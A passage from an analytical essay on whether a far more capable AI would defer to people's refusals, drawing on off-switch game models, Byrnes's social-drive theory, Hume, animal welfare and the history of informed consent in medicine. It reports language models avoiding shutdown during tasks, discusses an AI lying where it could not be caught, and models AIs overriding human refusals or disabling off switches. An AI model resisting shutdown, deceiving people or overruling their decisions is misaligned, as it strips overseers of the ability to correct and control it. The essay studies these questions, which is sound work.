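People can also value their own freedom without caring about anyone else's. In *Egalitarianism is not Equality*, Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025) emphasize self-interest in explaining why some hunter-gatherer societies are relatively equal, including people's interest in their own status, resources and autonomy. In an experiment reported in *The 'I' in Egalitarianism* (Smith, Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues, 2025), Hadza participants objected to inequality mainly when they were the ones who lost out. Baylor University's *Hunter-Gatherer ‘Egalitarianism’ Is More Complicated Than We Thought* adds that even the most egalitarian groups are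 unequal in some respect. A band could therefore respect everyone's autonomy even if each member mostly disliked being bossed around. That dislike is probably much more common among social animals than a wish for others to be free.

### Pleasure and approval

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes proposes that two innate drives largely explain how people come to care about others' wishes for their own sake. "Sympathy Reward" makes it pleasant to think of a friend feeling good and unpleasant to think of her feeling bad. "Approval Reward" works the same way, but applies when the friend is thinking about you. It makes you want her to like you, and to credit you for helping her rather than blame you for harming her.

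Byrnes thinks that a powerful AI with only the sympathy drive would try to produce as much pleasure as possible. It might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin, or fill the universe with whatever matter feels the most pleasure. The AI would be benefiting others by its own standard, which is pleasure. If it also had the approval drive, it would care what people thought of it, and this would give it a reason to stop. A woman who wants to go on living her normal life would be horrified to learn what the AI intended, even though the heroin would make her feel wonderful.

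An AI that wanted approval might also get it by brainwashing people into admiring it. Byrnes hopes that pride could prevent this. People who have absorbed a standard often want to live up to it even when nobody is watching, and some judge themselves by how they would look to Jesus or a cartoon character, whose opinion they can't change. He is unsure whether such pride would last in an AI that had no realistic chance of getting caught.

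If Byrnes is right, the innate basis for deference takes only slightly longer to specify than the basis for sympathy, because the brain can use the same mechanism for deference and add the condition that the other person is thinking about you. He calls his theory of the underlying brain circuits a sketch, so this is only weak evidence about description length.

Approval Reward also doesn't guarantee deference, because its effects depend on whose approval you want and what those people admire. Someone whose neighbours admire zealous missionaries may win approval by pressing a religion on people who don't want it, while a forager whose companions mock anyone giving orders will win it by holding back. So the same innate drive could produce a paternalist in one society and a respectful neighbour in another. Byrnes thinks both drives reverse towards enemies, so that people enjoy seeing their enemies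 suffer and want to provoke them. He would leave those reversed drives out of an AI.

### A fluke, or many causes?

Soares thinks that histories like these make human kindness hard to reproduce. In "Niceness is unnatural", which *The Preference Fulfillment Hypothesis* quotes, he argues that the form kindness took in humans is highly detailed and "very contingent on the specifics of our ancestral environment". Yudkowsky makes a similar argument, listing about ten things that contributed to human kindness. For example, humans needed to trade favours, weren't clever enough to keep exact track of favours and kinship, and used empathy to model one another. In Christiano's summary of this view, perhaps 5% of alien species would be kind, and almost no AIs would be.

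Christiano thought the list supported the opposite conclusion. If a single unusual event had made humans kind, we might be an extreme case. But if ten separate causes each contributed a little, other species would probably lack some of them and have others, and the differences would tend to average out. He saw no reason to think humans had an unusually favourable set.

Suppose kindness has ten independent causes, and another species has an even chance of having each one. If each cause adds the same amount of kindness, about 89% of species will have between three and seven of the causes, and only one in 1,024 will have none. But if kindness requires all ten, only one species in 1,024 will be kind. Christiano assumes the causes add up. Soares's pessimism makes more sense if the kindness people would welcome needs many features at once.

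The models and ethnography give Christiano some support, because they suggest several routes to respecting others, and most of these don't depend on anything peculiar to humans. But the routes lead to different kinds of respect. A spider's retreat from a heavier rival is not a weaker form of buying a friend vanilla ice cream because they prefer it. The causes also aren't independent. Owners can hurt intruders, partners and friends can leave, and foragers can gang up on a bully. If one side could do none of these things, several causes of respect would disappear at once.

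Maynard Smith and Parker point out that the same conditions can lead to different stable patterns of behaviour, depending on how a species' ancestors behaved. They compare this to ostriches, antelopes and kangaroos, which all move fast across open plains but in very different ways.

Sotala considers the motive itself simple and thinks an AI wouldn't need the evolved rules that make human kindness give way to fear or envy, so it might be kind more consistently than humans are. The AI would then lack one source of human cruelty, but it would still need to acquire the motive.

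Christiano argues that training could make AIs kind, because developers train them to imitate humans, who are somewhat kind, and to behave in ways that people like. This training resembles partner choice and raises the same problem as Bob and Ann. Trainers who reward an AI for seeming considerate may get one that is considerate only when watched, unless they can detect its motives as well as people detect one another's.

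Christiano found one argument for a difference between humans and AIs more persuasive. Evolution mostly shaped human motives before humans were very clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more capable. This continued training could gradually remove any kindness that doesn't help the AI score well. He thought this would happen only if being kind put the AI at a disadvantage during training, for example if it often scored better by ignoring what people wanted.

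## Does deference survive when the benefactor is far more capable?

Most of the causes of respect described so far depend on the other party being able to fight back, leave or find allies. An AI far more capable than people might have nothing to fear from these. But Rosa's assistant could have other reasons to let her decide. She may know best what suits her, or the assistant may value her getting what she wants as an end in itself. As the capability gap (the difference in knowledge and power between benefactor and beneficiary) grows, some of these reasons weaken much faster than others.

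### Asking because she knows best

Suppose the assistant could replace Rosa's bath with a walk-in shower while she is staying with her sister. The change is worth 10 to her if she would like it and −10 if she wouldn't, and leaving the bathroom alone is worth 0. The assistant wants whatever she wants, and it is 60% sure she would like the shower. Going ahead without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If it phones her first and she always answers correctly, she gets the shower only if she would like it, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. If she gives the wrong answer 20% of the time, asking is worth 4, still more than the 2 from going ahead without asking.

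This is a version of a model that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) introduced in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot is designed to serve a human's preferences but is uncertain what they are. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the human decide whether to switch it off. If the human always decides correctly, the robot never does worse by letting the human decide, and it does strictly better when it is unsure whether the action would be good or bad. The robot then has no reason to disable its off switch, because the human will use the switch only to prevent a mistake.

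The table shows what happens as the assistant gets to know Rosa better.

| How sure the assistant is | Goes ahead without asking | Asks a Rosa who never errs | Asks a Rosa who errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 7.9 |

In this example, the assistant should ask Rosa before going ahead only if she is less likely to answer wrongly than it is to be wrong about her. An assistant that is 60% sure she would like the shower should ask even if she errs almost 40% of the time, but one that is 99% sure should ask only if she errs less than 1% of the time. If she refused, the second assistant would still be about 96% sure that she would like the shower, and it would treat her refusal as a mistake.

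Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. To a sufficiently capable AI, most adults might look like that toddler. Designers can't easily avoid this by making the AI underconfident, because that would make it less useful. If an assistant were right about showers 99% of the time and Rosa only 80% of the time, always consulting her would lose an average of 1.9 per decision.

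Asking is worth more when a mistake would be disastrous. Suppose a bad plan would mean a loss of 1,000 instead of 10, because the work might bring down the ceiling, and Rosa knows the house. An assistant that is 99% sure of its plan can expect −0.1 from going ahead and about 5.9 from asking. Similarly, Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that a human's request to shut down is evidence that carrying on could be catastrophic. But if the assistant were 99.99% sure of its plan, going ahead would be worth 9.9 and asking only 8.0, even with the ceiling at risk.

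When mistakes would do little harm, a very small chance of a misleading answer can be enough to stop an AI from asking. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives an example in which an AI called Rob is 90% sure that Alice would like an expensive hotel, which could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her. Booking it without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking a perfectly reliable Alice first is worth 40.5. If her answer has more than about a 1.2% chance of misleading Rob, Rob does better by booking without asking. The answer might mislead Rob because Alice is lying or deceiving herself, or because Rob mishears her.

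Neth also distinguishes deferring to people from learning from them. If listening takes no time or resources, a standard rational agent is always willing to hear what Alice thinks, but it can then ignore her. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case, or doubts it will draw the right conclusions, may even avoid information that could mislead it. Rob is right to overrule Alice for being probably mistaken only if he started with sensible beliefs about her. That may be hard to ensure, since designers turned to the off-switch game partly because they find it so hard to specify what people want.

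Another 2017 paper, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, extends the model to any pattern of human error and any beliefs the robot might have. The robot still isn't guaranteed to defer in this more general model.

### What the other person knows

Rosa may often make mistakes and still know things the assistant doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) study cases in which a person and an AI each have information the other lacks. In one example, an AI has code for deleting files from a person's computer. The person knows whether the computer runs the old or the new operating system, and the AI knows which system the code suits. Old-style code does little harm on the new system, but new-style code crashes the old one. If the AI always asks, the average result is worth 1. If it runs old-style code without asking and asks only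 about new-style code, the average is 1.75. So even an AI that serves a perfectly rational person may do better by sometimes acting without permission.

Garber and colleagues prove that an AI never needs to defer if it observes everything the human observes, and can always defer if the human observes everything the AI observes. When neither observes everything the other does, giving the human more information or the AI less can, surprisingly, make the AI defer less.

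People are more likely to have special knowledge of their own wishes than of anything else. Relatives often predict patients' choices wrongly, so it is usually worth asking the patient. But an AI that could predict the patient's answer almost perfectly would learn little by asking. It might also learn what the patient wants from other sources. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that in their model, the human is the robot's only source of information about what the human wants. If the robot had other sources, it might disable its off switch, learn what the human wants from those sources, and then decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) therefore treats the absence of other sources as a further condition for deference, alongside the AI's uncertainty and the human's competence.

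*Should Robots be Obedient?*, by Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), shows how deference could fade gradually. In their model, a person gives a robot a series of orders, some of them mistaken, and the robot uses them to work out what the person wants. A robot that obeyed every order could never do better than the person's own decisions, so the ideal robot sometimes disobeys, unless the person never errs. As it learns, it obeys less and less, until it follows only the orders it would have chosen itself. The robot takes longer to learn from people who err more often, but they eventually gain more from its disobedience.

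This works only if the robot can represent everything the person cares about. If its model leaves something out, the robot disobeys too much, and people may be worse off than with one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant details to the model makes the robot obey more and does much less damage. Milli and colleagues suggest starting with a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and records what it would have done otherwise. If it would often have disobeyed even a first order, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying.

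The robots in these models always try to satisfy people's preferences, but as they learn more they stop letting people decide. An assistant like this could override Rosa's refusal because it believed she really wanted the shower, much as Wright's imagined system might push a frightened patient into treatment. So the better an AI understands people, the weaker this reason for respecting a refusal becomes. The off-switch game also can't explain why an AI would care about people's preferences in the first place, because, as *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out, the result assumes an AI that is already trying to satisfy them.

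A benefactor who follows their own standard would change in a similar way. A carer concerned only with Rosa's health would at first need to ask her where it hurt, but might stop asking after getting a good enough scanner.

### Creatures that can't fight back

In 1751, David Hume imagined a rational species living among humans, but so weak in body and mind that it could never make them feel its resentment. He thought that humanity would require people to treat these creatures gently, but that justice would place no restraint on people, in a passage Zagorac quotes in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*. Hume added, in the rest of the passage quoted in *Hume on Resentment*, that the creatures would have to give up whatever people coveted, that they would keep their possessions only with people's permission, and that only "compassion and kindness" would hold people back.

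Gentle treatment, as Hume describes it, is close to benefiting others by one's own standards, because the weaker creatures may receive kindness but have no right to decide anything. His account also fits the hawk–dove model, in which intruders stop giving way once the value of the prize exceeds the harm they would suffer in a fight.

Hume added that humans already stood in this relation to animals. He said Europeans had been tempted to see American Indians in the same way, and had thrown off the restraints of humanity as well as justice. The Europeans were wrong about the people they conquered, but the example suggests we can't rely on gentleness either when the stronger side has something to gain.

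In *Hume, The Circumstances of Justice, and Paternalism*, Ridge (2011) objects that Hume's best answer to his usual critics commits him to "an odious form of paternalism". Pollock (2016) replies that Hume had a plausible moral reason for leaving these creatures out. On Pollock's reading, they cannot feel "the pain of dependence", the unease of depending completely on someone more powerful. Creatures that could feel it would have reason to resent being left out.

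Most people would presumably feel this pain if they depended completely on an AI, so on Pollock's reading, Hume might say the AI owed them justice. That would give the AI a moral reason to let them run their own lives. But Hume was also explaining why people in fact respect one another's claims, and unhappiness that the AI could safely ignore would not give it a motive to respect theirs.

Power might also make a benefactor worse at noticing what others want. In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), Galinsky and colleagues asked some people to recall having power over someone, and others to recall someone having power over them. Each person then drew a capital E on their forehead. About a third of those who had recalled having power drew it backwards from the viewpoint of someone facing them, compared with about an eighth of the others. But *Many Labs 3* (2016), a much larger project,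 repeated one of the paper's experiments at about 20 universities and found no effect of power. A 2015 meta-analysis by Hall, Schmid Mast and Latu found that people with more power or status were slightly better at reading others on average, though results varied a lot between studies.

This research therefore gives us little reason to think that power makes people unaware of others' wishes. It is also weak evidence about someone with complete and lasting control, because remembering a time when you were in charge is a very mild form of power. An AI would probably understand people better as it became more capable, but it is harder to know whether it would still give their wishes any weight.

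Humans often give some weight to the wishes of people who can't retaliate. The deciders in Cologne controlled payments to strangers who couldn't punish them, yet many deciders never removed an option. But they had grown up among people who could punish or reward them, and they may have carried their habits into the experiment.

### When nobody could catch you

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Steven Byrnes uses a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist to ask whether such habits would survive in an AI with overwhelming power. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed, but the pessimist thinks this happens only because getting caught is at least slightly plausible. The pessimist argues that a superintelligent AI could plan lies that nobody could conceivably discover, and then nothing would stop it from lying. The pessimist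 adds that people tend to start behaving badly or strangely when they have unchecked power or no social contact.

The optimist isn't convinced that power always corrupts, and mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for thirty years and, in the optimist's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. Human pride may need occasional contact with people whose approval matters. If so, designers might be able to build an AI without this need, though the pessimist doubts it.

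The optimist's best argument rests on the details of Byrnes's shame. He dreads being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, yet he is happy to disagree with someone in public, knowing they will think less of him, if he is confident he is right. He seems to care more about being honest and correct than about what others think. If Rosa's carer took the same kind of pride in respecting people's choices, she would be ashamed to trick Rosa into moving, even if Rosa never found out and was happier afterwards. An AI that only feared being caught would instead wait until it had a plan that couldn't fail.

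Byrnes concludes that motives of this kind can survive extreme differences in power, but only if they develop in the right way. He describes two ways a man might become proud of his knowledge of wine. He may want the admiration of friends who admire wine experts, or he may love wine first and then come to admire people who know about it. Byrnes worries that an AI that started from other people's admiration would learn to seem honest, because that is easier than learning to be honest. He is more hopeful about starting from something the AI enjoys for its own sake. For example, an AI that hated being confused might come to take pride in explaining things clearly and truthfully.

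It is less obvious what would lead an AI to take pride in deferring to people. Humans may do so partly because they dislike being bossed around, and so may admire people who don't give orders and want to be like them. But an AI that hated being told what to do would probably resist correction, so this could be a dangerous motive to give it.

Byrnes also admits that someone who knew about AI but had never met a human would find his route to honesty convoluted. Pessimists doubt that anything so complicated would stay stable under unprecedented differences in power. Optimists answer that it may seem complicated only because nobody has yet found the right terms to describe it, a difficulty that also arose with description length.

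### A reason that doesn't depend on the gap

If an AI values respecting people's refusals for its own sake, becoming more capable doesn't weaken that value. Thorstad uses this point to criticize an argument by the philosopher Elliott Thornley. Thornley proves that, under certain assumptions, an AI will prevent people from pressing its off switch if it expects to do better by staying on. One assumption is that the AI cares only about the results of interfering with the switch, not about the interference itself. An AI that cared about respecting people's preferences would not meet this assumption. It might prefer to keep running if nobody objected, but to stop once someone asked it to.

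Thorstad compares this to a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when told. He says his dog "does not always do what I want, but he will not eat me." The dog shows that an animal can want one thing and still do another when asked. But the dog depends on its owner for food, so its obedience doesn't show how a stronger party would treat a weaker one.

Some AI systems also behave differently when asked to stop. In a study by Schlatter and colleagues that Thorstad describes, thirteen language models were working on a list of maths problems when they learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When a message also told them to comply with shutdown requests, GPT-5 never avoided shutdown and o3 did so 2% of the time, but Grok 4 still did so 72%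 of the time. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting when the instructions explained how to comply. These results suggest that much of the resistance came from trying to finish the task. But the models had no chance of permanently escaping human control, so we can't infer from these results what they would do if they had one.

As an AI becomes more capable, it gives up more good by respecting a refusal. Suppose an assistant values respecting Rosa's refusal at 5, however capable it is. If it could improve her life by only 2, by its own standard, it would leave her alone. If it could cure her arthritis and rebuild her house, improving her life by 50, it would overrule her. Deference would survive only if the assistant valued it more as its powers grew, or treated a refusal as ruling out an action however much good the action would do. The second seems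 more robust, but it would leave Rosa with her arthritis if she refused the cure because of a misunderstanding that the assistant couldn't clear up.

### Parents and children

Parents know much more than their small children, who cannot retaliate or leave. Yet parents let children decide quite a lot. When Nucci and Smetana (1996) interviewed American mothers of five- and seven-year-olds, the mothers thought their children should have some choice over matters such as clothes, food, games and friends. They set firmer limits on matters that involved safety or other people.

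This is roughly what we would expect from the off-switch game. A five-year-old is the best authority on whether she likes her red jumper but a poor one on whether to cross the road. Mistakes about jumpers also do little harm, so a parent can let her be wrong. But many parents seem to want more than an accurate prediction of her tastes. They want her to practise choosing, or they think what she wears is her own business.

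Parents also have reasons to be considerate that an AI might lack. Evolution has given them a strong attachment to their children, and they may one day depend on those children for company and care. Parents usually hand over more decisions as the gap in ability closes, starting with clothes and ending with careers and marriages. The gap between people and a rapidly improving AI would more likely widen, so an AI that treated people as children might never hand over those decisions.

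### Hens, dogs and cows

The capability gap between humans and other animals is lasting, and animals can do very little to retaliate. Christiano thinks people care slightly about cows getting what they actually want. Soares suspects that people who set out to help fish would end up changing the fish into something people liked better. The way people already treat animals offers some support for both views.

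Animal welfare scientists sometimes let animals choose between conditions. In 1965, a British government committee recommended against keeping hens on floors of fine hexagonal wire and favoured a heavier rectangular mesh. The committee was trying to benefit hens by its own idea of comfort, and nobody had yet tested which floor hens preferred. When Hughes and Black (1973) let hens choose, the birds preferred the fine wire, which gave their feet more support.

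Later researchers measured how hard animals would work for what they chose. Hens that are about to lay will push through heavy doors to reach a nest, sometimes working as hard as hungry hens do for food. In 1996, scientific advisers to the European Commission cited hens' strong motivation to nest. A 1999 European Union directive banned bare cages from 2012 but still allowed cages with a nest, a perch and somewhere to scratch.

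This modestly supports Christiano's claim. Lawmakers gave some weight to what hens want, even though hens posed no threat and farmers had to pay for the changes, but they gave much more weight to cheap eggs. The tests also let hens choose only among the options people were considering, and didn't examine whether hens wanted to be farmed at all.

Breeding looks more like what Soares feared. People have bred laying hens that rarely want to sit on their eggs, because a sitting hen stops laying. They have also bred meat chickens with enormous appetites, so they grow quickly. Farmers have to overrule that appetite in the parents of these chickens, keeping them hungry partly for their own good, because they would become lame or die early if they ate as much as they wanted.

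Farmers breed chickens mainly for profit, so pets are a fairer test of what people do when they want to help. Many owners love their dogs and go to great trouble over which food or walk a dog prefers. Most American owners also have their dogs neutered. They do this to prevent unwanted puppies and some diseases, or to make the dog easier to live with, and they give little weight to whether the dog wants to mate. Norwegian law generally forbids neutering a dog without a special reason, such as its health. Norwegians and Americans have different ideas of what is good for a dog, but both decide by those ideas rather than by the dog's preferences.

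The French bulldog became the most popular breed in the United States in 2022. People find its flat face charming, but it makes breathing difficult for many of these dogs. Their owners don't mean any harm, and many spend large sums on surgery to help them breathe. Over thousands of years, people have bred wolves into animals that enjoy human company, much as Soares would have fish learn the meaning of friendship.

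Christiano could answer that he was considering a weaker species that could communicate clearly, and dogs can't talk. People would find it much harder to neuter an animal that asked them not to. But a dog that struggles on the vet's table already objects clearly, and its owner holds it still because the dog doesn't understand what the treatment is for. A sufficiently capable AI could say, perhaps correctly, that people who refused its help didn't understand what the help was for.

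## What does medicine's move to informed consent show?

For most of medicine's history, doctors believed that patients who disagreed with them didn't understand what the treatment was for. The American Medical Association's 1847 code of ethics required patients to give their doctor's prescriptions "prompt and implicit" obedience, without letting their own "crude opinions" interfere. If a patient was in danger, the doctor was to warn the patient's friends, and to warn the patient only if absolutely necessary, preferably through someone else. The doctors who wrote the code believed that careless words could shorten a sick person's life.

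The code also required doctors to be gentle, keep secrets and stay with patients they couldn't cure, so it is a clear example of benefiting others by one's own standards. The attitude behind it was very old. *Making Health Care Decisions*, a 1982 report by a US President's Commission, quotes a text from the time of Hippocrates that advises doctors to conceal "most things from the patient". Oliver Wendell Holmes gave graduating medical students much the same advice in 1871, according to *A half century of electronic fetal monitoring and bioethics*. Yet by the late 1970s, American doctors overwhelmingly preferred to tell patients the truth about cancer.

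### Two surveys, sixteen years apart

In a survey of 219 doctors in Chicago that Donald Oken published in 1961, 90% generally preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. Tomori, Angelos and Bennett add in *Communication* that even the doctors who did tell patients often avoided the words "cancer" and "malignancy".

For *Changes in Physicians' Attitudes Toward Telling the Cancer Patient* (1979), Novack, Plumer and colleagues sent the same questionnaire to 699 medical staff at a university hospital in 1977. Of the 264 who replied, 97% preferred to tell patients they had cancer.

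Only 38% of the staff replied, and those who favoured telling may have been more likely to reply. But even if everyone who didn't reply had opposed telling, 37% of the staff would have preferred to tell, compared with 10% in 1961. The two surveys also covered different hospitals and relied on doctors' own reports, which may not match what they did. Other surveys support the earlier result. Aljubran (2010), in *The attitude towards disclosure of bad news to cancer patients*, cites one from 1953 in which 31% of 442 Philadelphia doctors said they always told patients the diagnosis, and one from 1960 in which only 16% of 5,000 doctors said so.

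Doctors in both 1961 and 1977 said they had learned their policy mainly from clinical experience, though the two groups had learned opposite lessons. Novack and colleagues concluded that doctors were still following emotional convictions instead of research. The doctors in 1977 emphasized medical school and hospital training more, and thought they were less likely to change their minds.

### Telling everyone or asking each patient

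A doctor who tells every patient the truth may be following her own standard, that people ought to face it, rather than deferring to her patients. Suppose 90 out of 100 patients want to know their diagnosis. Her policy suits those 90, and telling nobody would suit the other 10. Only a doctor who finds out what each patient wants can satisfy all 100.

Oken and Novack asked about doctors' usual policies, so their surveys can't show whether doctors would have changed course for a patient who wanted something different. A more recent survey, *Disclosure of gynecological cancer diagnosis*, compared the views of doctors and other healthcare providers with those of patients in an Islamic setting. It found that 99.3% of providers and 84.2% of patients favoured telling patients they had cancer, but only 6.7% of providers favoured telling them about a poor prognosis, compared with 36.3% of patients.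 The providers were more united than the patients on both questions. If they all followed their own preferences, many patients would hear a diagnosis they didn't want to hear, and others would never learn a prognosis they wanted to know.

### What the courts required

Courts addressed the matter in rulings on consent to treatment. The table shows what the main decisions required, as well as what was required by the Nuremberg Code, which judges wrote after trying Nazi doctors for experiments on prisoners.

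| Decision or code | What doctors or researchers had to do |
|---|---|
| *Schloendorff* (New York, 1914) | Get the patient's consent before operating |
| Nuremberg Code (1947) | Get voluntary consent from research subjects who understand the experiment and its hazards |
| *Salgo* (California, 1957) | Tell patients the facts they need in order to consent intelligently |
| *Bolam* (England, 1957) | Follow a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts |
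| *Canterbury v. Spence* (Washington, DC, 1972) | Disclose risks that a reasonable person in the patient's position would think significant |
| *Sidaway* (House of Lords, 1985) | Warn of risks, mostly by the standard set in *Bolam* |
| *Montgomery* (UK Supreme Court, 2015) | Disclose risks that matter to a reasonable person or to this particular patient, and reasonable alternatives |

In *Schloendorff*, Judge Cardozo wrote that any mentally competent adult has a right to decide what happens to their own body. But the case was not about what a doctor had to tell the patient first, and the patient lost. For decades afterwards, doctors usually only had to name the operation and describe it briefly. *Salgo* later introduced the phrase "informed consent" and a duty to volunteer information.

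The court in *Canterbury* based the standard for disclosure on what a patient would want to know. Judges elsewhere had usually based it on what doctors customarily told patients, which was a weak test if that was very little. Ten years later, the President's Commission counted only nine states that used a standard like *Canterbury*'s and 26 that relied on professional custom. Several state legislatures had brought back the older standard, usually at the urging of medical societies.

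Even the standard in *Canterbury* protects a typical patient better than an unusual one. To win damages, a patient normally has to show that a reasonable person would have refused the treatment after hearing about the risk. Judges chose this test because injured patients may sincerely but wrongly believe that a warning would have changed their minds. North Carolina's supreme court rejected the test in 1982 because it gives less protection to people with uncommon fears or religious beliefs.

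British courts took longer to give up the professional standard. Mr Bolam broke his hips during electroconvulsive therapy. His doctors had not warned him of the risk or given him a drug to relax his muscles, but he lost his case because some responsible doctors followed the same practice. Mrs Sidaway also lost, although her surgeon had apparently not told her that her spinal operation carried a small risk of damage to the spinal cord.

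Nadine Montgomery was a small woman with diabetes, which meant a risk of about 9% to 10% that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician didn't mention this because she thought that women who heard about the risk would ask for a caesarean, and that caesareans were not in their interests. The obstetrician may well have been right about what her patients would choose. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was left with severe disabilities. The UK Supreme Court ruled that the choice belonged to the mother.

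The law still allows exceptions, for instance in emergencies or when the information would seriously harm the patient. According to *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?*, people also still accept that doctors may withhold some information, on the grounds that patients might worry too much or fail to understand it. *Should non-disclosures be considered as morally equivalent to lies* quotes a doctor who wrote in 1927 that every physician should cultivate lying "as a fine art". Few doctors today would agree with him, but the paper points out that we still accept silence from doctors on matters where a lie would outrage us.

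### When the family decides

Most of these legal decisions are based on the assumption that patients want to choose for themselves. For *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy*, Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues (1995) interviewed 800 people aged 65 and over at senior citizen centres in Los Angeles County, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. The interviewers described a person with incurable cancer and asked what the doctor should say and who should decide about life support.

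| | Korean American | Mexican American | African American | European American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the patient the diagnosis | 47% | 65% | 88% | 87% |
| Tell the patient that death is likely | 35% | 48% | 63% | 69% |
| Let the patient decide about life support | 28% | 41% | 60% | 65% |

At least 90% of each group thought the doctor should tell the family. Mexican Americans who used more English and mixed more with other Americans were more likely to favour telling the patient the diagnosis (83%, compared with 60% of other Mexican Americans). But they were no more likely to want the patient to decide about life support. The participants were volunteers, so they may not represent their communities.

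Blackhall and colleagues recommend asking patients whether they want to hear the news and make decisions themselves or have their families do so. They argue that pressing autonomy on someone who doesn't want it may be another version of "doctor knows best". A patient who wants her son to decide has a preference about who makes the decision, and a deferential doctor would respect it. Asking is difficult, though, because asking a patient whether she wants to hear bad news already suggests that there is some.

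Families can't simply speak for the patient either. Aljubran describes a Saudi study in which only 51% of 264 people attending hospitals would tell a patient about an incurable cancer rather than tell the family. But in a small survey of 114 Saudi cancer patients, 113 wanted to know everything about their illness.

Attitudes in Japan have been mixed. Blackhall and colleagues cite earlier research that found doctors in Japan, as in Spain, France and Eastern Europe, rarely told patients they had cancer. In a study from 2000 that Aljubran cites, most American doctors and patients thought a doctor should tell the patient about an incurable cancer before the family, but only a minority of Japanese doctors and patients did. *Disclosure of cancer diagnosis and prognosis* (Miyata, Tachimori and colleagues, 2004) reports a mail survey of voters in Tokyo, in which 246 people, or 56%, replied. About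 two thirds wanted to be told their full diagnosis immediately. Of these, 70% would also accept the doctor's judgment about whether to tell them, and 66% would accept their family's. The studies used different questions, so they don't show how fast Japan changed, but by 2004 many people there wanted to be told the truth and didn't insist on a right to it.

Other countries also made this change later than the United States. In a 1991 study of 1,171 Italian women with breast cancer, described in *In the Literature* (1999), only 47% said they had been told they had cancer. In Saudi Arabia, 75% of doctors in a 1990s survey preferred to talk to close relatives instead of the patient, while in a later study 67% would tell the patient about an incurable cancer rather than the family. Even though Israel has legally required doctors to inform patients since 1996, *Truth-telling and doctor-assisted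 death as perceived by Israeli physicians* found doctors about evenly divided over telling patients the full truth about a poor prognosis.

### Did outside pressure change doctors' minds?

*The Doctor as Parent, Partner, Provider… or Comrade?* calls the causes of the change "notoriously difficult to pin-point". One explanation is that doctors gave way to outside pressure. They had withheld information from patients for more than two thousand years, and they stopped within a generation of the Nuremberg trials, the civil rights movements and the first lawsuits over informed consent. If this explanation is right, doctors' deference to patients depended on unusual events and might disappear if the pressure did.

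The timing doesn't fit very well with the idea that the courts drove the change. By 1971, American appeal courts had decided only about 90 cases in which consent was a major issue, and in 1975–76 it came up in just 3% of the malpractice claims in one study. Most of these patients were suing because a treatment had injured them and nobody had warned them of the risk, not because a doctor had hidden a cancer diagnosis. Still, doctors may have feared lawsuits more than the numbers justified.

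The Nuremberg Code's influence is also hard to trace. The President's Commission found it remarkable that none of the most important court decisions on consent to treatment relied on or even cited the Code. The profession's own rules changed late. According to Saint Joseph's University's *Truth-Telling in Medicine*, the American Medical Association's code didn't mention honesty towards patients until 1980, three years after Novack's survey.

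Patients might have gained more power over their doctors in other ways, but the threat of retaliation or of losing a patient may do little to make a benefactor defer while it can hide what it is doing. Patients could already dismiss a doctor in 1847, and under the code they were asked only to explain why. Tunstall-Pedoe's *The truth, the whole truth, and nothing but the truth* gives King George VI as an example of how doctors avoided telling even heads of state what was wrong with them. A king could punish a doctor for this only if he found out, and changing doctors would not have helped him much if they all thought it kinder to say nothing.

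### Had patients always wanted the truth?

A more hopeful account is that patients had always wanted the truth, and doctors began telling them once they learned this. In 1950, Kelly and Friesen reported that 89 of 100 cancer patients preferred to know they had cancer, and that 82 of 100 people without known cancer would want to know if they had it. Otis Bowen, a doctor in a small Indiana town, asked 477 of his patients whether they would want to know, and Time reported that 96.5% would.

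These samples may exaggerate the demand for the truth, because people often approve of what has already happened to them. According to Time, 85 of Kelly and Friesen's cancer patients said they already knew what they had. The American Cancer Society's surveys of the general public, which Aljubran describes, gave much lower figures. When interviewers asked whether a person with cancer "should be told", 63% clearly said yes in 1948, 64% in 1955 and 60% in 1962.

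The two sets of results may be compatible, because the Society asked about "a person" and the doctors asked patients about themselves. The Saudi studies show a similar gap between what people would tell someone else and what patients want to hear. Many of these Americans may have wanted the truth for themselves but thought other people couldn't bear it. If so, the doctors who kept quiet in 1961 had much the same attitude as much of the public.

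But if patients did want the truth, doctors had plenty of chances to learn this before 1961. Kelly and Friesen published their results in a surgical journal, and a national magazine reported them. Eleven years later, 90% of Oken's doctors still preferred not to tell patients. Relatives and doctors often misjudge what patients want, but better information apparently wasn't enough to change what most doctors did. They also had to give patients' wishes more weight than their own fear of doing harm before their practice would change.

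That fear was partly a factual belief, which could have been wrong. One of the Philadelphia doctors surveyed in 1953 described a patient who seemed healthy until he learned that he had cancer, then lost interest in life and died. The Spectator's *A Doctor's Journal* reported in 1959 that a consultant in Manchester had told about 230 selected patients with early cancer what they had. The most common reaction was approval, and the second most common was to deny having been told. Doctors who learned that the news seldom devastated patients could have started telling them without becoming more deferential, because telling would no longer look harmful by the doctors' own standards.

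### Better treatments

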